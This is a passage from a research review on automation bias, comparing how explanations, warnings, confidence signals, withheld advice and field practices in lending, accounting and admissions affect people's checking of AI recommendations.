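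*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments on citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. In one, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the other, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the underlying computer code. An explanation that restores a cue to errors should both raise ratings of correct claims and lower ratings of incorrect ones. The code also contained evidence, but most participants presumably found it harder to use. However, the participants were rating claims, and professionals with a queue of cases may not open the citations.

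*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes between evidence and explanations. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

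Some explanations of images are easier to check than a plain heat map. A program can name a feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and mark where it detects that feature, so the dermatologist can check whether the feature is there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), such explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

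When explanations improve average results, the gain can come from people accepting more right advice rather than catching more errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have reduced underreliance without making people better at catching the AI's mistakes.

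## Experiments on warnings, confidence signals and withheld advice

An explanation is meant to show why an AI gave a particular answer. Developers can also tell reviewers how likely an answer is to be wrong, or withhold answers that are probably wrong.

### How much a warning tells the reviewer

Warnings differ in how much they help a reviewer decide what to check. A failure-mode warning describes the kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong. A confidence signal is a number, colour or phrase that shows how likely a particular output is to be right.

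| Intervention | Example | What it helps a reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| General caution | "AI can make mistakes" | Whether to be careful at all |
| Overall error rate | "10% of outputs are wrong" | How much checking is worthwhile on average |
| Failure-mode warning | "Often wrong on bedside X-rays" | Which kinds of case to check |
| Confidence signal | A red light beside one output | Whether to check this case |

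Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays. Portable machines at the patient's bedside took 200 of them, and the program is wrong on 30% of those (60 errors) and 5% of the other 800 (40 errors). A radiologist who double-checks only the bedside X-rays covers 60% of the errors. A radiologist who knows only that 10% of the program's outputs are wrong would have to double-check about 600 X-rays to cover as many.

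A general caution or an overall error rate can lead the radiologist to check more cases or reject more advice, but it doesn't help them choose which. A warning about a specific failure mode does, though it could also make them careless about everything else. Suppose the radiologist used to double-check 800 X-rays at random, and those X-rays included about 80 errors. If the warning leads them to check only the 200 bedside X-rays, they do 600 fewer checks but let 20 more errors through.

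A confidence signal can narrow the search further, because some bedside X-rays are easy and some ordinary ones are hard. In the second section's example, the cue appeared on 60 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, so checking those 150 outputs would cover the same 60 errors. But a confidence signal requires rating every output separately, and the ratings can be wrong.

### General cautions and overall error rates

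Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the two least specific interventions on non-experts. Participants imagined they were clinicians and decided whether pictures of tissue showed a fictitious disease. They had learned that the answer depended on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI suggested answers for 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

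In the first experiment, 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

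| Experiment | What participants had | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | No AI, general warning | 4% | 6% |

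Vicente and Matute recommend highlighting an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The first experiment only weakly supports this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, and this was the only clear difference between groups. The earlier findings that Vicente and Matute cite are also mixed. Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected people's use of an automated aid, while Kim and Song found that people accepted less advice after reading either figure than after reading none.

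Not knowing the error rate does not seem to have been the main reason students followed the AI's wrong suggestions. The AI was wrong on 16.7% of the pictures. Students who had read no figure estimated 22.3% on average, which was closer than the estimates of either other group, but they still followed wrong suggestions most often.

The general warning reduced errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had read the warning still made errors on 32% of these pictures when they had the AI's suggestions, although they could have caught every mistake by looking at the colours. Those who had read the same warning but worked alone made errors on 4%.

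Vicente and Matute also tested whether people would keep making the AI's mistakes once they no longer had its help. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning kept making them, with significantly more errors than people who had never used it. The warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, and Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection. That is plausible, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either.

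In the first two experiments, the warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy on pictures that the AI got right. The task was easy enough that a suspicious participant could look at the picture and see that the AI was correct. When people can't check the answer themselves, a general warning could make them reject right and wrong advice alike. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a bias warning made people less likely to trust a fair model.

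Other general cautions have done little. Vered and colleagues, whose study Vicente and Matute also describe, told participants that the AI's advice was sometimes wrong and that they could contradict it. The participants still followed its wrong recommendations. The students in Skitka's study missed as many errors when the screen told them to verify every prompt.

### Telling people where an AI fails

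An older study of more specific warnings had mixed results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, some workers worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer plus a description of how the AI performed on that type of item.

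Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only three of the ten from two problem groups. For the reviews, these groups were texts of fewer than 50 words and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For the satellite images, they were images of clouds or glaciers and images of meadows or golf courses, and for the birds, two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. A typical description stated that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item.

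People who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. Workers without AI already labelled about 90% of the satellite images correctly, while the AI was right on only 73% of the items, so its answers could do little to improve theirs. People who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers in any of the tasks.

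The woodpecker results are the best evidence that a warning describing an AI's failure mode can help people catch its errors. People working without AI could often tell the two species apart. Those who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse, and those who also saw the warning did about as well as people without AI.

In the review task, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the problem items. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. But there were only two possible answers, so an AI that is right 20% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them on the problem ones would have been right on 26 of 30 reviews, or 87%. Participants in all three conditions scored lower than the AI alone, which was right on 73%.

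The higher accuracy in the review task came from ordinary items, where people who had seen descriptions relied more on the AI. This suggests that failure-mode warnings could reduce underreliance as well as overreliance, because knowing where a system fails may give people a reason to trust it elsewhere.

There appear to be few, if any, published experiments that test failure-mode warnings on professionals doing their own kind of work. Professionals might benefit more than Cabrera's participants did, because a radiologist who learns that an output is doubtful can often work out the right answer. But they might also benefit less, because Cabrera's participants saw the description beside each item it applied to, whereas many professionals would have to remember a warning they had read in a manual and recognise the cases it covers.

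The developer must also have found the failure mode and been unable to remove it. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this is common, since fixing one problem can cause others and collecting the necessary training data can be expensive. They recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures and tell users how to respond, because people start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

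### A traffic light for each recommendation

The group that ran the planted-error trial in Pakistan has since tested a confidence signal on doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained to use AI. They worked on six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

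The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. Three language models from different developers rated each recommendation, and the average of their ratings determined the color of the light. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

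Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the improvement came from the three vignettes with planted errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. Some of it may have come from the other three, if a reassuring rating made doctors more willing to accept good advice. In the group's first trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points, so the signals may recover around half of such a loss, though the two trials used different doctors and a different AI model.

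The gain may not come from the traffic light alone, because the doctors who saw the light also saw the benchmark figure, and no group saw only one of the two. Most of the benefit probably came from the light, since the benchmark figure was the same for every vignette and could not show which three recommendations contained errors. But the figure may have made doctors take the light more seriously.

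According to the trial's registry entry, the light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above the benchmark but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so its rating would not be an independent check.

The trial probably overstates how reliably the light would turn red for the errors doctors meet in practice. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made, and it could detect them if it could produce the right answer itself. When a model's own answer is wrong because of a faulty account of a disease, the same fault is likely to affect its rating of that answer.

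### When the rating is wrong

Ratings based on agreement can fail when every rater makes the same mistake. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical question-answering system that generates eight answers to each question. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

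The result shows that all eight answers can agree and still be wrong, and that agreement becomes less informative on hard questions, where reviewers most need help. The 13.4% is not an estimate of how often Qazi's green light would be wrong, because all eight answers came from one small language model (about 8 billion parameters), and models from different developers should share fewer mistakes.

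Wang and colleagues also challenged each unanimous answer with evidence against it. The system abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. An abandoned answer is therefore considerably more likely to be wrong, but the system kept about three-quarters or more of its wrong answers.

A green light on an AI error may do more harm than no light, because it can stop a reviewer from checking. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of an AI's errors without any signal, 90% of those with a red light and 10% of those with a green one. If the light turns red for 70 of 100 errors, the reviewer catches 63 of those and 3 of the other 30, or 66 in total. If it turns red for only 40, the reviewer catches 36 of those and 6 of the other 60, or 42 in total, which is fewer than the 50 caught without a light. With these figures, the light has to flag more than half of the errors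 before the reviewer catches more with it than without it.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were much less likely to resist a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it. The citations served as an informal confidence signal, and the result suggests that such signals risk giving false reassurance.

A red light on a correct answer can cause underreliance in the same way. In the earlier experiment on hedged answers, hedging lowered people's acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones. Developers can reduce false reassurance by making green lights rare, as Qazi and colleagues planned to do, but doctors who see red or orange beside most good advice may learn to ignore the colours.

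The effects of confidence scores on beginners may also take years to appear. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends adding confidence measurements to AI-assisted diagnosis and describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to overreliance. It cautions that only a dedicated, long-term study could assess how confidence scores affect their training.

### Showing less detail

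People can misread detailed ratings, so more detail does not always help. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's mid-range probabilities made radiologists less accurate. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing an AI's detailed score with a few broad categories, with boundaries chosen to counteract people's mistakes.

Suppose a bank finds that its loan officers reject too many applicants with middling default scores, which barely predict who will repay. It could show officers only whether a score is above 0.8. An applicant with a score of 0.55 would then look the same as one with 0.2, and the officer would have to decide based on the rest of the file, without the detail that had been making decisions worse.

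*Calibrated Coarsening* reports a randomised experiment on loan approvals with professional loan specialists, who had a financial incentive to decide well. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) write in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, the registration for a follow-up, that the first experiment showed simplified signals can improve decisions despite the lost information. The follow-up, planned for 200 to 300 loan officers, would test whether it helps to set the signal boundaries for each officer based on their past decisions.

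### Withholding advice that is probably wrong

A system can also withhold advice on a doubtful case and leave the decision to the professional, which is called selective prediction. Researchers have usually estimated its benefits by assuming that people who receive no advice decide as they would if the AI did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states.

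The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each condition has its own standard treatment. The clinicians first handled three cases alone, then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. In three of those six, the researchers had classed at least one of the AI's predictions as potentially harmful.

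The AI showed every score to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced the potentially harmful scores with a message that the model "defers to you", but still showed its scores for the patient's other conditions. The researchers, who knew the correct diagnoses, chose which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so this was close to a best case.

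The table covers only conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful. An unneeded treatment is one for a condition the patient did not have, and a missed treatment is a failure to treat a condition the patient did have.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Potentially harmful predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
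| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments, which remained 11 percentage points above the level without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may be the more dangerous mistake in respiratory failure. The overall accuracy of clinicians who received the message was between that of the other two conditions. It was lower than without AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

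Clinicians may have interpreted the missing AI score for pneumonia as a sign that the patient did not have it. That would be an omission error like those radiologists make when software leaves a tumour unmarked, except that here the software indicated that it was withholding a prediction. Before starting, the clinicians also had to confirm that a deferral was not a prediction that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily, and that clinicians therefore gave less thought to pneumonia.

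Neither explanation fits the results perfectly. Clinicians who thought a condition less likely should have treated it less often whether or not the patient had it, so unneeded treatments should have fallen below 40%. They did not, but that estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 19% to 68%). The cases without AI always came first, and missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both AI groups, so tiredness or haste in the later cases may also have contributed.

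Familiarity with AI may help people interpret a deferral. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, missed treatments were 13 points more common when the AI withheld its prediction than when there was no AI. Among the 78 who had used one, the difference was only 2 points. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small for a formal comparison.

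Hiding all of the AI's output for a doubtful case might avoid the problem, because clinicians would not see scores for some conditions while the score for another was missing. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier conservation study by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate predictions. In a hospital, though, clinicians would also lose the good predictions about the patient's other conditions.

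### Short training in AI

Many employers will find it easier to train staff than to redesign software, but the evidence so far shows that short courses do not fully prevent automation bias. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a course and still scored lower when the LLM's advice contained planted errors. Some of the medical students studied by Hayden and colleagues did worse after using a chatbot, despite an introductory lecture on AI.

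Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so the most direct evidence is still Skitka's experiment, in which training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The content of a course probably matters more than its length. A lecture on the general limitations of AI, like a general caution, may leave doctors more suspicious without making them better at choosing what to check. A course could instead teach doctors how the system they use fails, with practice on real examples. It could also teach them to treat a deferral as a reason to consider a condition, which Jabbour and colleagues suggest might reduce missed treatments.

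### Answering before the advice appears

Software can require reviewers to record their own answer before it shows the AI's. This guards against anchoring and lets reviewers treat disagreement with the AI as a sign of a possible error. In the pneumonia example from the second section, the radiologist and the program disagree on 260 of 1,000 cases, which include 80 of the program's 100 errors. A second look at those cases would therefore cover most of the program's errors.

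Disagreement is a weaker cue when people and AI find the same cases difficult. If the radiologist were right on only 40 of the 100 cases that the program got wrong, disagreement would reveal 40 errors. The other 60 would look like agreement between two independent judges, which a reviewer might find especially reassuring.

There is little evidence yet that answering before seeing the advice, rather than after, changes the final result. Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of the order on accuracy in their dermatology experiments. Answering first also does not prevent underreliance. The physicians in Chanda's study answered first and still made more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether committing to an answer made the physicians more stubborn.

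Other designs slow people down without asking them for a full answer. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 200 online workers. The researchers tested "cognitive forcing functions", small obstacles that make users stop and think, such as a timer that prevents a quick response. When a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people performed better with these obstacles than with explanations.

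The participants disliked the obstacles, and those who tended to think things through benefited most. The obstacles may therefore help least with people who are quickest to accept advice. According to Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such obstacles better than consumers. Buçinca's group has also built a system that asks users questions to gauge how much they rely on the AI, and intervenes more when they rely on it heavily.

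Another drawback of requiring an answer first is that the professional must do the whole task every time, so the AI saves no labour. A hospital could reduce this extra work by combining the requirement with a failure-mode warning. In the example at the start of this section, radiologists would record their own reading first only for the 200 bedside X-rays, where the program makes 60% of its errors, and would see its answer immediately for the other 800.

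## Field studies in lending, accounting and university admissions

In most of the experiments so far, participants' answers had no consequences. At work, the loans an officer approves are either repaid or not, and the officer may have a target for the number to approve. Field studies include these pressures, along with long queues and tired staff. Researchers can also use profits and defaults, instead of test scores, to measure what people add to an AI's recommendations.

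### What a lender never finds out

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan.

| AI recommends | Officer decides | What the lender later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve | Reject | Nothing |
| Reject | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing |

A loan officer who approves an applicant against the AI's advice will find out if this was a mistake. An officer who wrongly rejects an applicant will not, whether the decision went against the AI's advice or followed it. The lender's records therefore don't show commission errors in which an officer followed wrong advice to reject someone.

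Default rates can make good overrides look bad. Suppose an AI recommends approving 800 of 1,000 applicants and rejecting the other 200. Of the 800, 40 would default, and of the 200, 100 would repay. An officer who always follows the AI has a default rate of 5% and turns away 100 good borrowers. A second officer also approves 40 of the 200, and 32 of them repay. The second officer's default rate is higher, at 5.7% (48 in 840), but they turn away only 68 good borrowers. The extra approvals make money if a default costs the lender less than four times what it earns on a repaid loan.

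To find out whether the people it normally rejects would repay, a lender could lend to a random sample of them, though it would lose money on many of those loans. Without such a sample, researchers have to study only approved loans or make assumptions about the rejected applicants.

### Contradictions that loan evaluators noticed

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2026) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw or did not see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

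In all four conditions, the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone. This is unusual, since the pooled studies in an earlier section found that people with AI usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Tian Lu explains in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, that the algorithm was already highly accurate. The gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes.

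Wang, Zhang and Lu found that disagreement with the algorithm had a nonlinear effect, improving decisions up to a point and then making them worse. Suppose an algorithm is right on 90 of 100 applications. An evaluator who overrides five recommendations, four of them wrong, raises the number of right decisions to 93. An evaluator who overrides 30, including nine of the ten wrong ones, corrects nine mistakes but makes 21 new ones, leaving 78 right decisions.

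The most useful sign of an error was a contradiction in the algorithm's own output, such as a recommendation to reject an applicant that listed a steady income and prompt past repayments among its main factors. Evaluators were more likely to override recommendations that seemed to contradict themselves, and these overrides were more likely to improve the decision. According to Arizona State University, showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers, without a significant increase in approvals that ended in default.

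When evaluators merely disagreed with the algorithm about an application, they overrode it more often, but this did not improve their decisions. This fits the pneumonia example in the second section, where a radiologist who overrode the program at every disagreement gained nothing. A contradiction in the rationale is stronger evidence than a disagreement, because it points to a problem with the algorithm.

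The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the rationale, but they did not assign contradictions to applications at random, so the contradictory cases may have been easier to correct for other reasons. Contradictions also can't expose every error, because an algorithm can be wrong even when all the factors it considers support its answer.

In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, narrative explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations without improving their decisions. The narrative form may be the reason. A language model justifying a rejection can leave out whatever doesn't fit, while a plain list of factors may include a fact that casts doubt on the rejection, such as a steady income.

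Evaluators may also need detailed information about a case to notice when it contradicts the machine's explanation. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. Those who had both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone.

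Lu and Zhang attribute this to "active rethinking". Evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked, and some of these combinations exposed the machine's mistakes. Predictions became more accurate and the gap between men and women narrowed, so stricter lending probably doesn't fully explain the lower default rate. The two studies differ, however, in that evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* improved on the algorithm even without its rationale, so explanations may not always be necessary.

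### Putting a price on each override

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much loan officers gained or lost by departing from an AI's advice at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender's AI decided every application alone. The lender then brought back loan officers, partly because a new cap on interest rates limited how much the AI could charge risky borrowers.

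The AI now recommends whether to approve each loan and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the application at random to an officer, who usually meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer then makes the final decision and must give written reasons.

For each approved loan, Chen and colleagues calculated the company's profit, subtracted the profit it would have made on the AI's terms, and divided the difference by the amount the borrower had drawn. If a loan of 100,000 yuan earned 9,000 yuan and would have earned 8,000 on the AI's terms, the officer contributed 1%.

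The analysis covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers' average contribution was 0.21%, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. The officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

The table shows which circumstances were associated with larger or smaller contributions. The average gain is so small that any of the harmful circumstances could cancel it.

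| Circumstance | How the researchers detected it | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Soft information, which is hard to turn into data | Longer notes, or notes on business prospects, family support or the reasons for a lawsuit | +0.2 to +0.5 points |
| Personal ties and poor incentives | Officer and borrower from the same home town, an officer behind colleagues in loans approved, or weak supervision of remote staff | −0.6 to −1.0 points |
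| Algorithm aversion and mental fatigue | Borrowers with other loans, requests for data the AI had already processed, peak hours, or days around national holidays | −0.2 to −1.5 points |

One officer told the researchers that more than a decade in the job gave officers "better judgement than the model". But the signs of algorithm aversion are ambiguous. An officer who asks for figures that the AI has already processed may distrust the AI, or may be checking its work. Borrowers with several debts may also be harder to assess, whatever the officer thinks of algorithms.

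The average gain may come more from generous lending than from catching the AI's mistakes. Officers approved larger loans than the AI did, averaging 161,846 yuan compared with 126,947, at lower interest rates and for longer terms. Differences in loan size accounted for most of the differences in profit. The company almost always recovered at least the principal, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates, so a larger loan usually meant more profit.

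The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's smaller loans. It seems to leave out of the AI's results what the company could have earned by lending the difference to someone else.

This could affect the result for soft information too. Officers have to justify their decisions in writing, so those who want to lend more than the AI recommends may write longer notes. Longer notes would then be associated with higher profits even if the information in them had no value.

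In July 2024, the company began explicitly evaluating officers on the quality of approved loans as well as their number. Afterwards, soft information added more to profits and personal ties reduced them less, but algorithm aversion and fatigue reduced them more. Officers who must answer for defaults may prefer to trust their own judgement, even when they are tired. However, the policy applied to every officer at once, so other changes that year could also explain the results.

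The data exclude rejected applications, because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping them. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little for valuing overrides, since the company told them that officers rarely reject loans the AI has approved. Nearly all the missing applications would then be ones that both the AI and the officer rejected. But some of those applicants might have repaid, and an officer who rejected them because the AI did would have made a commission error that this study can't detect.

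### More freedom to adjust the AI's credit limits

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the value of discretion in a randomised experiment. It involved 428 companies that let their customers pay for goods later, a form of lending called trade credit. The companies subscribed to a service whose AI scores customers and recommends how much credit to give each one. The researchers gave half of the lenders a slider for adjusting these limits and told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information". (Costello was on the service's advisory board.)

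The lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Departures from the recommended limits increased by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it.

Lenders with the slider had better results overall, as measured by their customers' later payments and credit scores. But the slider made a detectable difference to credit risk only for private companies with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. A small company's online presence apparently gave the AI enough information to make up for missing financial statements.

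Lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks when competing for a customer, but their future sales orders also increased more. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. An audit of credit risk alone would count these overrides as mistakes, even if they were profitable.

### When a banker approves the AI's advice

A person with the final say can also change how much other people trust the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied this at one of Germany's largest savings banks. Bankers saw an AI's advice about investing in personal loans and could change it before customers received it. The bankers changed the kind of advice considerably, but its average quality did not fall.

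The researchers then gave customers money to invest. After making an initial choice, each customer received advice from an AI alone, joint advice from a banker and an AI, or the same joint advice attributed only to the banker. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off. Knowing that the banker had used an AI made little difference to how closely they followed the joint advice.

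The benefit therefore came mainly from customers' greater willingness to take the advice. A follow-up online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust, and found no evidence that people followed the advice because they thought it was better. This trust helps customers when the advice is good, but it could also lead more of them to follow wrong advice, even if the banker had never checked it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human involvement can reduce customers' aversion to algorithms "for better or worse".

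### Accountants and the AI's confidence scores

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied software that sorts transactions into categories and shows accountants a confidence rating for each suggestion. They used records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants.

Experienced accountants intervened more often when the software's confidence scores were low. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* suggests that they may be better at interpreting the scores. Junior accountants were more likely to accept even suggestions that the software had flagged as uncertain, according to Stanford's business school. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize" the AI's suggestions. Junior accountants may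 therefore be prone to both overreliance and underreliance.

A junior accountant can use a low score to decide which transaction to check, but not to work out the right category. A junior who has no better answer may reasonably accept the AI's. In that case the remedy would be to pass the transaction to a senior colleague, not to display the score more prominently.

Choi and Xie supplemented these records with a pilot experiment, which they describe as preliminary, on the possible effects of AI errors. According to MIT Sloan, they are concerned that accountants still tend to follow the AI when it suggests diverging categories for uncertain transactions. Following the AI is not always a mistake, because more than one category may be defensible for such transactions. But it could make a company's accounts inconsistent if the AI treats similar payments differently.

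The study found that accountants who used the AI software produced ledgers that were 12% more detailed and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Neither figure measures how many errors they caught, since a detailed ledger completed quickly can still have expenses in the wrong category. Firms and accountants also chose whether to use the software, so those that did may already have been better organised.

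### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

University admissions have no equivalent of a loan default, and often no single right decision, so Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* whether applicants' chances depended on arbitrary features of an algorithm. A highly selective American university had stopped requiring standardised test scores, and its admissions officers instead saw a score from 1 to 10 reflecting each applicant's predicted chance of admission. The officers could use the score to decide which applications to read early or examine more closely, but it did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

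The researchers built two models in the same way, training one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%). These scores were about two points apart on average. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. This let the researchers test the effect of a lower score without knowingly giving anyone a worse prediction.

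Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score appeared and 4.0% of those whose lower score appeared. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 1.1). It did not grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, as it should have if officers were relying heavily on the score they saw.

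The experiment rules out a large effect in percentage points, but it was too small to rule out an increase of 1 point, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, from 4% to 5%. An applicant might care about such an increase, even though it would affect few decisions.

Lee and colleagues also give two possible explanations for the result. The officers may have largely ignored the scores, or they may have used them but recognised that small differences meant little. The researchers take the higher admission rate among high-scoring applicants as evidence that the scores mattered, but the models predicted admission from applicants' records, so these applicants would have done better even if nobody had looked at the scores.

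If officers ignored the scores, they avoided the models' arbitrary differences but also gained nothing from the models' predictions. The experiment can't show whether officers exercised good oversight or were indifferent to the scores. It also provides little evidence of how they would treat a direct recommendation to reject an applicant. In the Greek grading experiment, by contrast, teachers saw a complete mark that they could leave unchanged.

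### Why field results can look better than laboratory ones

In several of these studies, professionals improved on the AI's results or at least did not worsen them, while wrong-advice experiments often found large losses. The findings differ partly because wrong-advice experiments focus on cases the AI gets wrong, whereas the lending studies mostly report profits or defaults across many cases. When an AI is usually right, a few good overrides can raise the average even if loan officers miss most of its errors.

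Professionals at work may also know something the AI does not, whereas in a vignette experiment both usually see the same facts. The loan officers in Zhejiang could ask an applicant about a lawsuit, and Costello's lenders could draw on their own dealings with a customer. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in *Management Science*, describes a similar result at an American car parts chain, where letting people adjust the forecasts that the inventory algorithm used raised profits by 4.92% on average. The adjustments were particularly helpful for products with little past data.

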